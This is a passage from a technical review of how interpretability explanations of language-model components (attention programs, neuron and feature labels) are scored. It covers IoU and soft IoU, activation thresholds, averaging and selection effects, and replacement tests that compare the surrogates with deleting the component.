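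Even the smallest nonzero tolerance, one token, is large for an event that lasts a single token. Cheng and colleagues criticise an older tolerance-based score because it can give a perfect result to serious errors when an object is about as small as the tolerance, and can drop from 1 to 0 after a tiny change. *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) describes similar jumps in normalized surface distance when the tolerance is close to the size of a pixel. It reduces the problem by representing outlines as fine meshes, which allow distances of a fraction of a pixel. Activations have no values between tokens, so the choice is between a tolerance of zero and a tolerance of one token.

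A tolerance also raises the score of random guessing. If a component is active on 10% of tokens, scattered independently, a random prediction falls on an active token 10% of the time but within one token of an active one 27% of the time. Reports of a tolerant score should include this baseline.

Measuring the displacement seems better than leaving it unpenalized. A tester can shift all the surrogate's predictions by one or two tokens in either direction and recompute IoU each time. If the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at a shift of one, the surrogate matches the right pattern with a consistent offset, which is easy to correct. If no shift raises the score much, the errors are not a simple displacement. For long events, a list of how many tokens early or late each predicted start and end falls is more informative than any percentile.

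### Where the activation threshold puts the edge

Where a run of active tokens starts and ends depends on the chosen activation threshold. Suppose a feature has the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 on seven consecutive tokens, and a surrogate predicts activity on the middle three.

| Threshold | Tokens above it | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.60 |
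| 0 | 7 | 0.43 |

The surrogate gets a perfect score at one threshold and a mediocre score at another, although the feature is unchanged. Pang and Zhao found that the choice of cut-off can also change which of several predictions scores highest. They applied the cut-off to graded predictions rather than to the reference, but the arithmetic is the same. Among four types of prediction, a faint one had the highest IoU at a cut-off of 0.25, a balanced one at 0.5 and an oversized one at 0.75. The cut-off can also change the number of events. Two squares joined by a faint bridge formed one object at 0.25, two at 0.5 and none at 0.9.

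*Network Dissection* and its successors usually keep only the top 0.5% of activations, so the resulting IoU provides no evidence about the rest. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tried to explain the lower activations too. They clustered each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, then searched for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU in each range. In the last layer of an image network, the average IoU fell steadily from 0.27 for the weakest range to 0.09 for the strongest.

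IoU was highest for the weakest range of activations, but this does not show that weak activations are easier to explain, because the formulas for that range were the least informative. Formulas like "black OR blue OR grey", which is true somewhere in nearly every picture, made up 93% of those for the weakest range and 37% for the next, but at most 1% for the three strongest. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range received such formulas, so the search appears to return them when there is nothing to find.

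In the middle ranges, some neurons became more specific as activation rose. One responded to streets in general at lower values and to streets in particular settings at higher ones. Others responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as a neuron whose ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when they considered only the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that both figures depend on subjective judgements of which concepts are related.

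The lower ranges also seem to affect what the network does. Erasing the activations in the weakest range changed the network's prediction for 9.7% of inputs, and erasing those in each of the others changed it for 11.6–13.8%. Erasing the usual top 0.5% changed it for 12.9%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the lower ranges probably cover many more positions, so each activation in them may matter less. In language models, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that suppressing only the range linked to a concept impaired that concept about as much as suppressing the whole feature, with less harm to other concepts.

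Some of the structure in the lower ranges may come from the method. La Rosa and colleagues noticed that lower activations tend to surround the objects detected at higher activations. An image neuron's map is coarse, and enlarging it by interpolation creates a slope of intermediate values around every peak. A formula for a middle range could then describe whatever usually surrounds the object, even if the neuron does not respond to those surroundings. Ranges also have an upper limit, so a pixel where activation exceeds that limit counts as inactive, and a correct label that covers the pixel gets a false positive.

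*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) found much less sensitivity to the threshold. Its method keeps an input only if the ratio of its activation to the neuron's median is high enough. Raising the required ratio from 4 to 12 barely changed any of the label scores, because the most informative inputs passed every time. All of these settings select from the strongest activations, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on lower ranges. It suggests that a label for a neuron's strongest activations is fairly stable, but the label may still be wrong for the rest of the range.

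### Sweeps and graded scores

An auditor can ask for IoU at several activation thresholds, such as the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5% of activations and everything above zero. If the score is high at the strictest thresholds but collapses at lower ones, the surrogate describes only the strongest activations. Counting everything above each threshold as active is best because it avoids the false positives that an upper limit creates.

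Lowering the threshold also raises prevalence, which raises the score of a surrogate that predicts activity everywhere. A report should therefore show that baseline at each threshold. It should also show the whole curve, because its best point can mislead. When Pang and Zhao scored each type of prediction at its most favourable cut-off, the faint type moved from last place to first, although it did well only in a narrow range.

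Graded scores avoid choosing a threshold. Soft IoU in fact summarises a sweep. The smaller of two values is the length of the range of thresholds that both exceed, and the larger is the length of the range that at least one exceeds. Adding these up over all tokens gives

soft IoU = total intersection over all thresholds / total union over all thresholds

If the surrogate predicts 1 on the middle three of the seven tokens above and 0 on the rest, the minima sum to 2.7 and the maxima to 3.9, so soft IoU is 0.69. This score fairly reflects that the surrogate gets the peak right but misses the weaker activity around it.

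However, soft IoU requires the surrogate's predictions and the component's activations to be on the same scale. If researchers divide all activations by the largest one in the corpus, and a single token elsewhere has a value of 10, soft IoU for this run falls from 0.69 to 0.09. Correlation doesn't depend on the scale, but a few strong activations can dominate it. A surrogate that outputs only yes or no also loses points on any graded score for not predicting strength, even though it isn't meant to predict it. The threshold sweep is easier to interpret for such surrogates.

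### Test pairs on either side of the rule

To find exactly where a component switches on, a tester can pair each hard negative with a nearly identical input that fits the surrogate's rule. If the surrogate is "four-digit years", one pair could be "in 1987" and "in 987". For the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", a pair could be two copies of the same river image, one tinted green and the other blue.

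Each pair lets us check, without a threshold, whether the activation is higher on the input where the surrogate predicts activity. A component unrelated to the rule would pass about half of the time, so it would pass five independent pairs in a row only about 3% of the time. The size of the difference also matters. If a feature's activation falls only from 8.0 to 7.8 when the year loses a digit, the feature passes the check, but the rule has put the boundary in the wrong place.

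Pairs can also test position. When a word is added before the year, the activation should move with the year, and separating "not" from "delete" shows which word the feature follows. The tester also needs pairs in which the edit doesn't change whether the rule applies, such as "in 1987" and "in 1986". If the activation changes as much in these pairs as in pairs where the edit does change whether the rule applies, the component is sensitive to something other than the rule.

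These pairs cover only the boundaries implied by the surrogate's own rule, so they won't reveal a trigger that the rule omits. As with other hard negatives, the results don't carry over to ordinary text. The pairs are most useful for a surrogate that already has a high IoU, because its remaining errors may lie close to the boundary.

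## Averaging, selecting and reporting scores

A published IoU usually combines the scores of many sentences or pictures. Researchers also often choose which surrogate or threshold to report after seeing how each one scored. Both steps can change the reported number substantially without changing any prediction.

### Where the averaging happens

Pang and Zhao describe a metric as a series of five choices, of which the formula is only one:

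1. *Prediction representation*: keep graded values, or turn them into ones and zeros at some threshold.
2. *Target extraction*: treat everything active as one target or split it into objects, and compare whole areas or only edges.
3. *Target matching*: compare cell by cell, or pair each predicted object with a real one.
4. *Score computation*: apply a formula such as IoU.
5. *Metric reporting*: give one value, a curve over all thresholds, or the curve's mean or maximum.

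Two papers that both report "IoU" may use the same formula but differ in every other choice. These choices also produce a score for only one image, so researchers have to decide how to combine the images. A *pooled* average divides the total intersection across all cases by the total union, as *Network Dissection* does. A *per-case* average computes an IoU for each case and takes the mean. The table shows both for an invented surrogate and two documents.

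| Document | Intersection | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| long program listing | 900 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| short email | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| pooled | 901 | 1,010 | 0.89 |
| per-case average | | | 0.50 |

The pooled score is a weighted average of the two IoUs, with each document's union as its weight, so the listing counts a hundred times as much as the email. Unions include false positives, so a case also gains weight when the surrogate overpredicts on it. For example, if a surrogate is perfect on 100 documents with one active token each, but wrongly marks 1,000 tokens in one other document, the per-case average is 100/101, or 0.99, and the pooled score is 100/1,100, or 0.09.

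Pang and Zhao compared per-case and pooled averages on 300 synthetic masks, divided equally into empty masks, small targets, large targets, multiple targets and thin structures. One type of prediction, which left out every component below a certain size, had an IoU of 0.552 per case and 0.936 pooled. Part of this gap comes from the 60 empty masks, which counted as 0 in the per-case average. Excluding them raises the per-case score to 0.689 and leaves the pooled score at 0.936, and the remaining gap is due to the averaging. Pooling also reduced the difference between this type and the best one, which scored 0.875 per case and 0.970 pooled without the empty masks. The difference was 0.186 per case but only 0.034 pooled.

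For attention heads, pooling weights each sentence roughly by its number of tokens, because every row of the attention table sums to 1. The pooled and per-case scores can differ even if all sentences are equally long. Suppose a program copies a head exactly on half of the sentences and misplaces all of its attention on the others. The per-case average of soft IoU is 0.5. When the sentences are pooled, the share of misplaced attention T is 0.5, so soft IoU is (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33. The formula in the paper by Hayes and colleagues covers a single table, so anyone repeating the measurement also needs to know how the tables were combined.

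Test cases can also come in groups, and Reinke and colleagues list non-independent cases among the common sources of error in validation. Suppose a hospital tests a program on ten images from one patient, scoring 0.9 on each, and two from another, scoring 0.3 on each. The average is 0.8 over all images but 0.6 if both patients count equally. Similarly, one long manual can dominate an average over sentences, which averaging within each document first prevents. Heads are grouped by model. TinyLlama and Llama-3B contain 83% of the heads that Hayes and colleagues studied, so scores from GPT-2 or BERT would have little effect on an average over all heads.

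### Inputs on which nothing happens

When the component is inactive throughout a sentence and the surrogate correctly predicts nothing, IoU is 0/0. Pooling avoids the problem, since such a sentence adds nothing to either total. A per-case average needs a rule. If a share e of the cases is empty on both sides, each of these counts as c, and the mean over the other cases is s, then

average = (1 − e)s + ec

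The rule therefore shifts the average by up to e, which is why the best prediction type in Pang and Zhao's benchmark could score either 0.70 or 0.90. The four prediction types kept the same order only because they were all equally blank on the empty masks.

Surrogates for a rarely active component can easily differ on inputs where it is inactive. Suppose a component is active in 20 of 1,000 sentences. A loose surrogate has an average IoU of 0.8 on those 20 sentences but also predicts activity in 49 of the other 980. A strict surrogate has an average IoU of 0.6 on the same 20 sentences and predicts no activity in the other 980.

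| Rule | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| both empty counts as 0 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| both empty counts as 1 | 0.947 | 0.992 |
| skip sentences empty on both sides | 0.232 | 0.600 |
| skip all sentences where the component is inactive | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Which surrogate scores higher depends on the rule. Counting empty sentences as 1 is especially misleading, because a surrogate that never predicts anything would score 0.98. Skipping every sentence in which the component is inactive leaves out the 49 false alarms. For a single headline number, pooling seems better than per-case averages of this kind. A better option is to report the average over the 20 active sentences alongside the share of inactive sentences with a false alarm (5% and 0% for the two surrogates).

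### The best program is rarely the intended one

Choosing what to report after seeing the scores can matter as much as averaging. In a small example from Pang and Zhao, oversized predictions scored 0.535 and predictions without small components scored 0.555 when all images shared one threshold, chosen to give the highest average. When each image had its own best threshold, the scores were 0.574 and 0.557, which reversed the order. Rescaling can also change the ranking. Stretching each prediction so that its values ran from 0 to 1 raised the score of faint predictions from 0.380 to 0.792 and moved them from last place to first.

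The search for programs involves far more choice. Hayes and colleagues compare each head's *best* program, the one in the library that scores highest, with its *intended* program, the one the language model wrote for that head.

| Model | Heads whose best program isn't the intended one | Mean soft IoU, intended | Mean soft IoU, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 95.8% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama | 99.9% | 0.28 | 0.67 |

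These means come from the appendix and differ from those in the main text. The percentages imply that the intended program won for only six of GPT-2's 144 heads and for one of TinyLlama's 704.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. This is plausible and fits their observation that a few recurring programs dominate Llama-3B. But a program that fits hundreds of heads describes what those heads share, which may be little more than an attention sink. The intended programs for GPT-2 average 0.46, within the 0.40 to 0.57 estimated earlier for a program that always attends to the first token. So the lead over that missing baseline may come largely from the selection.

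It would help to know how many different programs win. If a dozen programs cover most heads, they are general. If hundreds of programs each win one or two heads by tiny margins, many of those wins are probably luck.

### Why the highest of many scores is too high

Any score from a limited set of sentences is partly luck. Some programs do better on those sentences than they would in general, and choosing the highest score favours them. Suppose every program in a library has a true score of 0.50, and the measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 scores will be about 0.58 on average, and the highest of 704 about 0.59, even though all the programs are equally good.

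The inflation is probably smaller in practice. All programs are tested on the same sentences, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, and a program that is truly much better will score highest anyway. Luck of this size can't explain a rise from 0.28 to 0.67. The inflation matters more when an auditor compares candidates with similar scores or checks whether a score of 0.58 clears a limit of 0.55.

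Scoring the winner on fresh data removes this inflation, because its luck on the data used to choose it doesn't carry over. Researchers can write programs using one set of stories, choose among them on a second and report the winner's score on a third. Each story should go entirely into one set, since sentences from the same story resemble each other. Hayes and colleagues score their programs on stories that weren't used to write them, but they don't describe a further set for scoring the winner of the library search.

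Another useful check is to repeat the whole search after pairing each sentence with the attention table of another sentence of the same length. The best score from this search shows how well a program can do without any link between the words and the attention. For a sink head, this score would be high because the head attends to the first token whatever the sentence contains.

Evaluating on new data doesn't help if the score fails to measure something that matters. Hayes and colleagues use soft IoU for both selection and evaluation. For the invented head that links "she" to "Lily", the program that attends only to the first token would therefore still beat the program that finds the name when both are scored on new sentences.

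A second score can expose such an error if it measures something different, which Dice does not. For example, soft IoU without the first column would give the winning program 0. Hayes and colleagues also run the models with programs in place of heads, which gives them a second measure of a different kind. But if researchers also choose programs by the second score, they will favour programs whose errors it doesn't detect, so at least one measure should not be used in the search.

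### How much the pipeline changes a label's score

Labels in English bring further choices, because one language model usually writes the label and another judges where it applies. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measures the effect of such choices on sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with a target of about 250 active features per experiment. Each experiment varied one factor:

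- four text corpora;
- five random draws of ten example texts from the 100 that activated the feature most;
- two models that write labels;
- the original label and three rewordings;
- three types of autoencoder.

Gemini Flash judged every label. The study used four scores. *Simulation* is the correlation between the real activations and those the judge predicts from the label. *Detection* measures how well the judge separates activating texts from others, and *fuzzing* measures how well it recognises whether the tokens in a text are marked correctly. *Purity* measures whether the texts that fit the label have the strongest activations. The table shows how much of the variation in each score came from each factor for Pythia-160M.

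| Score | Corpus | Draw | Label writer | Rewording | Autoencoder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

These figures come from the appendix, and the main text differs in places (it gives 59% for draws in simulation). For Apertus-8B, the type of autoencoder accounted for at most 15%. A difference between two papers' scores is therefore weak evidence that one autoencoder is easier to interpret if the papers used different corpora or draws.

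The result for draws looks suspicious, though. The average simulation scores for Pythia's five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. If the draws were independent across the 239 features, these averages should differ by only a few hundredths. Apertus, a different model with different features, had almost the same pattern, with averages of 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something about each draw seems to have shifted the scores for all features together, so the 50% may overstate the effect of ordinary random sampling.

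The order of the features was also unstable, which a shift common to all of them wouldn't explain. On Pythia, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw shared, on average, fewer than one feature with the top ten in another, which is no better than chance. Picking the ten "most interpretable" features from a single draw may therefore be almost random. When only the wording of the labels changed, about seven of the ten stayed the same.

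Similar labels can receive different scores. In all five draws, for example, Pythia's feature 2208 received almost the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time.

Differences between corpora are harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently in computer code and in an encyclopedia. The corpus also limits which features can be scored. Of 258 Pythia features that were active in the main corpus, only 143 had ten activating texts.

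The study has limits, including a single judge and one layer per model, and it didn't test IoU. Calculating a program's IoU requires no judge and doesn't depend on wording, which avoids some of these problems, but the choice of corpus and the draw of test texts still affect the result. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends repeating an evaluation with several draws and calculating the *intraclass correlation*, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features. It treats values below 0.5 as unreliable. Across draws, the highest value for any of the four scores on either model was 0.35.

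### When scores disagree about one explanation

Even with a fixed pipeline, the same label can score high on one metric and low on another. Kim and colleagues credit this observation to earlier work and show how to use it in DECODE, their tool for inspecting features. If detection is high but fuzzing is low, the label probably captures the general context but misses which tokens matter. An example would be the label "mathematical text" for a feature that is active only on equals signs. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference, and reporting only the higher one would be worse.

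Agreement between scores doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. Kim and colleagues tested a rule that sorted features by applying fixed cut-offs to their scores and their similarity to other features. Among features whose activating texts had no coherent pattern, the rule labelled 58% as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as lacking a pattern. Three human experts identified 67–87%, with a classifier extending their judgements to features they hadn't inspected. However, each expert's F1 score, averaged over all categories, was only slightly higher than the rule's (0.37–0.41 against 0.36). One author also decided the correct answers with help from a language model, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

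### What a report must state

Pang and Zhao and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* both end with lists of what to report. Together with the selection effects above, they suggest that a reader needs the following to check a score:

- the corpus, how the researchers sampled test inputs from it, and how many draws they made;
- the activation threshold and any rescaling of activations or predictions;
- what they counted (tokens, events or whole inputs) and how they matched predictions to the reference;
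- the exact formula, since names such as "soft IoU" have more than one meaning;
- whether they pooled the counts or averaged over cases, with the weights and the rule for empty cases;
- which components they left out, and why;
- how many candidate surrogates they tried, which data and score they used to choose, and which data they used for the final score;
- for English labels, the models that wrote and judged them;
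- how much the score changed when they repeated the evaluation.

Publishing the true positives, false positives and false negatives for every sentence, or the sums of minima and maxima for soft IoU, lets anyone calculate the pooled score, the average per sentence or document, and the effect of any rule for empty cases. Readers can't use these counts to calculate scores at another threshold or find out how many candidates the researchers rejected, so the report also has to state the threshold and the number of candidates.

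## Testing whether agreement carries over to what the model does

Every score discussed so far compares a surrogate with a recording, so none shows whether the remaining differences affect the model's predictions. A program could misplace 5% of a head's attention and lose the only information that later layers use, or misplace 40% and change almost nothing. In a *replacement test*, researchers run the model with the surrogate's output in place of the component's and measure how the predictions change.

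### Running a model with programs in place of heads

Hayes and colleagues tested their attention programs this way. For one head and one sentence, the test has four steps:

1. Run the program on the sentence to get its attention table.
2. Run the model on the same sentence as far as the head's layer.
3. Discard the head's own table and use the program's table to average the value vectors.
4. Run the rest of the model as usual and record its predictions.

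The program replaces only the choice of where to attend. The value vectors still come from the model, so even a perfect result doesn't explain what information the head passes on.

Perplexity is the usual measure over many sentences. A model's *loss* on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A rise in perplexity is hard to interpret without a comparison. One comparison is *zero ablation*, which sets the head's contribution to zero and shows how much perplexity rises with no surrogate at all. As a second comparison, Hayes and colleagues sorted their programs into six categories, such as first-token and syntactic, and gave each head a random program from a different category than its own.

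They replaced heads cumulatively in descending order of soft IoU, so the heads with the best-fitting programs came first.

### What the replacements cost

Replacing 25% of the attention heads with programs raised perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16% on average. A 16% rise means the model typically gave the correct next token about 14% less probability than before. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1000% by the time 5–10% of the heads had been replaced.

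Zero ablation did much less damage than the wrong-category programs. It still did more damage than the chosen programs at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, however, the chosen programs and zero ablation were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced.

The wrong-category comparison is also imperfect because some "wrong" programs may have resembled the right ones, although the damage was still large. Hayes and colleagues checked whether the categories produce clearly different attention patterns, and the check failed for all three models.

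The programs came from TinyStories too, so Hayes and colleagues also tested the edited models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, physical, social and causal reasoning. They report no significant loss of accuracy with up to 30–40% of heads replaced. Each accuracy rests on 200 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035

so the 95% margin is about 7 percentage points either way. The comparison between an edited and an unedited model can be more precise, because both answer the same questions. If the edit changes whether the answer is right on 10% of the questions, in both directions equally, the margin for the difference is about 4.4 points. A real loss of three or four points on one benchmark could easily go unnoticed. Combining all six benchmarks would give 1,200 questions and a margin of 2.8 points for a single model.

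The benchmarks can detect severe damage. With wrong-category programs in a quarter of its heads, Llama-3B scored 48% on PIQA and 52% on COPA, no better than guessing between the two options each offers. But the benchmarks seem less sensitive than perplexity to moderate damage. In GPT-2, perplexity distinguished replacing heads with programs from deleting them at every level, while the benchmark curves for the two nearly coincided until about half of the heads had been replaced or deleted.

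Accuracy can also stay the same while the answers change. If a model scores 60% both before and after an edit, as many as 80% of its answers could have switched between right and wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which looks for simple rules that imitate models of tabular data, therefore requires a rule to come within three percentage points of the model's accuracy and to agree with the model case by case. It measures this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and requires a score of at least 0.8.

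### Easy to imitate, easy to delete

The replacement tests support using IoU as a guide. Across pairs of heads and programs, Hayes and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between soft IoU and the rise in perplexity. An auditor who can't run the model for every candidate can use IoU to decide which ones to test, as the researchers did.

But some of this correlation may come from the heads rather than from the programs. A head that mostly attends to an attention sink is easy to imitate, and removing it often reduces performance only slightly. A program can therefore have a high IoU with such a head and replace it with little loss in performance, even if it captures nothing else about the head. Hayes and colleagues interpret the TinyLlama result this way and think the programs' advantage comes from heads replaced later. They also suggest that the slight improvement on some benchmarks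 when few heads are replaced may resemble an effect of pruning.

The cost of deletion should therefore be part of the score. A simple version is

share recovered = 1 − (damage from the surrogate / damage from deletion)

This score is 1 for a perfect replacement, 0 for one no better than deletion, and negative for one worse than deletion. It would be about 0 for the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads, although those heads have the highest soft IoU in the model.

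*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a similar score for neuron labels, which an OpenAI team proposed in 2023, before the attention programs. A language model uses the label to predict the neuron's activations, and the researchers run the network with those predictions in place of the real values. They divide the resulting change in the network's output probabilities by the change from fixing the neuron at its average. The score is 1 minus this ratio. Because this took a lot of computation, the team mostly reported the correlation between predicted and real activations instead.

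Any such ratio is unstable when deleting the head does almost no damage, because small errors in the denominator then change the ratio a lot. For those heads, it is better to report both damage figures and conclude that the test can't distinguish a good program from a bad one.

### From misplaced attention to output error

A short calculation shows how far overlap can vouch for effect. Take one row of the attention table, with weights a from the head, weights b from the program and value vectors v. The head's output for that token is the sum of av over all the tokens it can attend to, and the program's is the sum of bv. The error is the difference:

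error = sum of (b − a)v

The program's excess on some tokens and its shortfall on others each add up to T, the row's share of misplaced attention (its total variation distance). The error is then T times the difference between two weighted averages, one over the value vectors that received too much attention and the other over those that received too little. Two averages can't be farther apart than the two most distant vectors. If that greatest distance is D,

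length of error ≤ T × D

This is a good argument for soft IoU. A score of 0.98 means an average T of about 0.01, so the average error is at most 1% of D if D is the same in every row. When T is zero, the program's output is identical to the head's.

At ordinary scores the bound is much less informative. It only limits how large the error can be, so a program with a low IoU can still cause little error if it misplaces attention among tokens whose value vectors are nearly the same. The bound is also relative to D, not to the size of the head's output. If most of the attention goes to a sink with a tiny value vector, the output is small, and an error well within the bound can be as large as the output.

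The invented head that links "she" to "Lily" has this problem. It gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, "Once", and 0.1 to "Lily". Suppose the value vector of "Once" is zero, and those of "Lily" and "ball" have length 1 and are perpendicular. Then D is √2, and the head's output is 0.1 times the value vector of "Lily".

| Program | T | Output | Length of error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
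| first token only | 0.1 | zero | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| wrong target | 0.1 | 0.1 × ball | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| right target, wrong split | 0.2 | 0.3 × Lily | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The program that attends only to the first token has the smallest error, but in this row it is identical to zero ablation. If many of TinyLlama's best-fitting heads have programs like this one, we should expect replacing those heads to be indistinguishable from deleting them.

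The example also suggests why wrong programs do more damage than deletion. A program that sends all the attention to "ball" would have an output of length 1 and an error of about 1.0, ten times the error from deleting the head. It is therefore much easier for a surrogate to beat a wrong program than to beat deletion.

The only program that finds the name has the largest error in the table, so explaining a head and replacing it can require different scores. Researchers can give that program credit by multiplying each program's output by a constant before measuring the error. A constant of 1/3 makes that program's output exact, while no constant brings the error of either of the others below 0.10.

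*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) does something similar for neurons in image networks, fitting a scale and an offset to the predicted activations before inserting them. The score then measures whether the explanation predicts the right pattern of activations, since the fit supplies their strength. Researchers should report the fitted constants, because a label or program alone doesn't contain them.

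A similar mismatch can appear when researchers study an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that matching predictions or matching mechanisms did not guarantee that two models agreed in attribution, meaning which parts of the input their answers depended on. It recommends checking agreement at the level researchers plan to analyze, such as attribution.

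### Earlier tests on neurons and features

Researchers had already found that a label could score well at predicting activations but poorly on a causal test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL as part of the OpenAI project. The researchers sampled 300 labels from the top 0.6%, all with a correlation of at least 0.8 between predicted and real activations.

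Their first test was observational. For each label, they collected sentences containing words that fit it and sentences containing words that activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.39. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. F1 correlated at −0.1 with the original score. All 300 labels had high original scores, and this narrow range would weaken any correlation, but the high scores clearly did not guarantee accurate labels.

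The second test used *interchange interventions*, which copy a component's value from one input into the model's run on another. Suppose certain neurons represent years. If researchers run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give those neurons the values they had for "The year after 2000 is", the answer should become 2001. Huang, Geiger and colleagues selected neurons by the scores of their labels and counted how often the answer changed as expected. On most tasks these neurons did about as well as randomly chosen ones, and only those selected using labels about numbers did better. Neurons selected by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words did far better.

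Part of this failure may come from trying to explain single neurons. Huang, Geiger and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, so even a perfect label might have failed. They concluded that explaining groups of neurons would be more promising, as would using a formal language, such as a programming language, instead of English.

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested English labels for learned features instead. They trained a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any token. Given each feature's label and the text, another language model predicted how active the feature should be. They then ran Pythia with these predictions in place of the real activations.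 The loss rose about as much as it did when they set the layer's output to zero.

The paper attributes this result to false positives. Even if the predictions were right for 99% of inactive features, about 320 features would be wrongly predicted active on each token, ten times the number that are really active. Precision and IoU would then both be about 0.09, even with all 32 active features predicted correctly. The labels were right for only about 80% of inactive features, which implies more than 6,000 false positives per token. Adjusting each feature's predictions to match how often it is really active removed many of these, but also removed correct predictions. The near-tie with deletion was measured after this adjustment, and the model did far worse without it.

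The attention programs did better when compared with deletion, at least in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but the two tests differ in difficulty. Hayes and colleagues began with the heads their programs fitted best and kept the model's own value vectors, while Paulo and Belrose's full test replaced every feature of a layer.

### Programs that replace a whole model

A stricter test is whether a program can replace an entire model. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) attempted this with small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting numbers, copying strings and matching brackets. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

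The method first translates the model's weights into a program. The translation is exact if one can replace the model's normalisation steps with linear ones. The program is usually far too long to read. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes every part whose removal barely changes the predictions, and replaces learned matrices with simple named operations where possible. In that example, this left three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one.

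Huang, Bakalova and colleagues check a program by its *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same top prediction at every position the model was trained on. A single mismatch fails the whole input. If an output has 20 positions and mismatches occur independently, a program that agrees with the model 99% of the time at each position has a match accuracy of 82%. To reach the 90% they require, it would have to agree about 99.5% of the time at each position.

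Some of the models also worked on inputs up to three times as long as those in training. The method found programs for all eight algorithmic tasks where this happened, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed for every model that could not handle longer inputs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues consider these failures informative because such models may not contain a short algorithm. They expect large language models as a whole to be too varied for a simple program, though parts of them might not be.

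Match accuracy still ignores differences in probability that leave the top prediction unchanged. And a program that passes at 90% may fail on one particular kind of input that makes up the other 10%. This matters because the method selects the shortest passing program, which favours programs close to the limit.

### Rare failures in an average

Perplexity penalizes mistakes much less, because it averages the loss over all tokens. The 16% rise in perplexity corresponds to an average increase in loss of 0.148. The loss could have risen by that amount on every token, or by 5 on 3% of the tokens and not at all on the rest. A rise of 5 means the correct token became about 150 times less likely.

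Replacing a single head with a program can do even more damage without being noticed. If the program ruins the prediction on one token in 1,000, again raising the loss on those tokens by 5, perplexity increases by only 0.5%. Those tokens could be the ones that follow a rare trigger, which an auditor might care about most. Evaluators can catch this by checking the loss token by token, starting where the program and the head disagree most, and reporting it separately for each known trigger.

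An average over tasks can hide failures too. When Sok and colleagues removed the 12.5% of heads with the strongest sinks from Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 0.649 to 0.643. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that the model must solve in writing, fell from 0.861 to 0.317. The six benchmarks used for the attention programs are all multiple-choice, so they might miss this kind of damage.

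Perplexity and accuracy can also rank two edits differently. At 25% pruning in Llama-3.1-8B, removing sink heads gave a much worse perplexity than a rival method that uses weights and activations (20.6 against 10.8), but a higher average accuracy (0.631 against 0.572).

### When other components compensate

A replacement can also look harmless because the rest of the model compensates for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for the same effect with single attention heads. They calculated a head's *direct effect*, the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token without passing through later components, then replaced that output with the head's output from unrelated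 text. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the token's score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed such compensation. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model's prediction improved without the head. A small rise in perplexity therefore doesn't prove that a program has reproduced what the head does.

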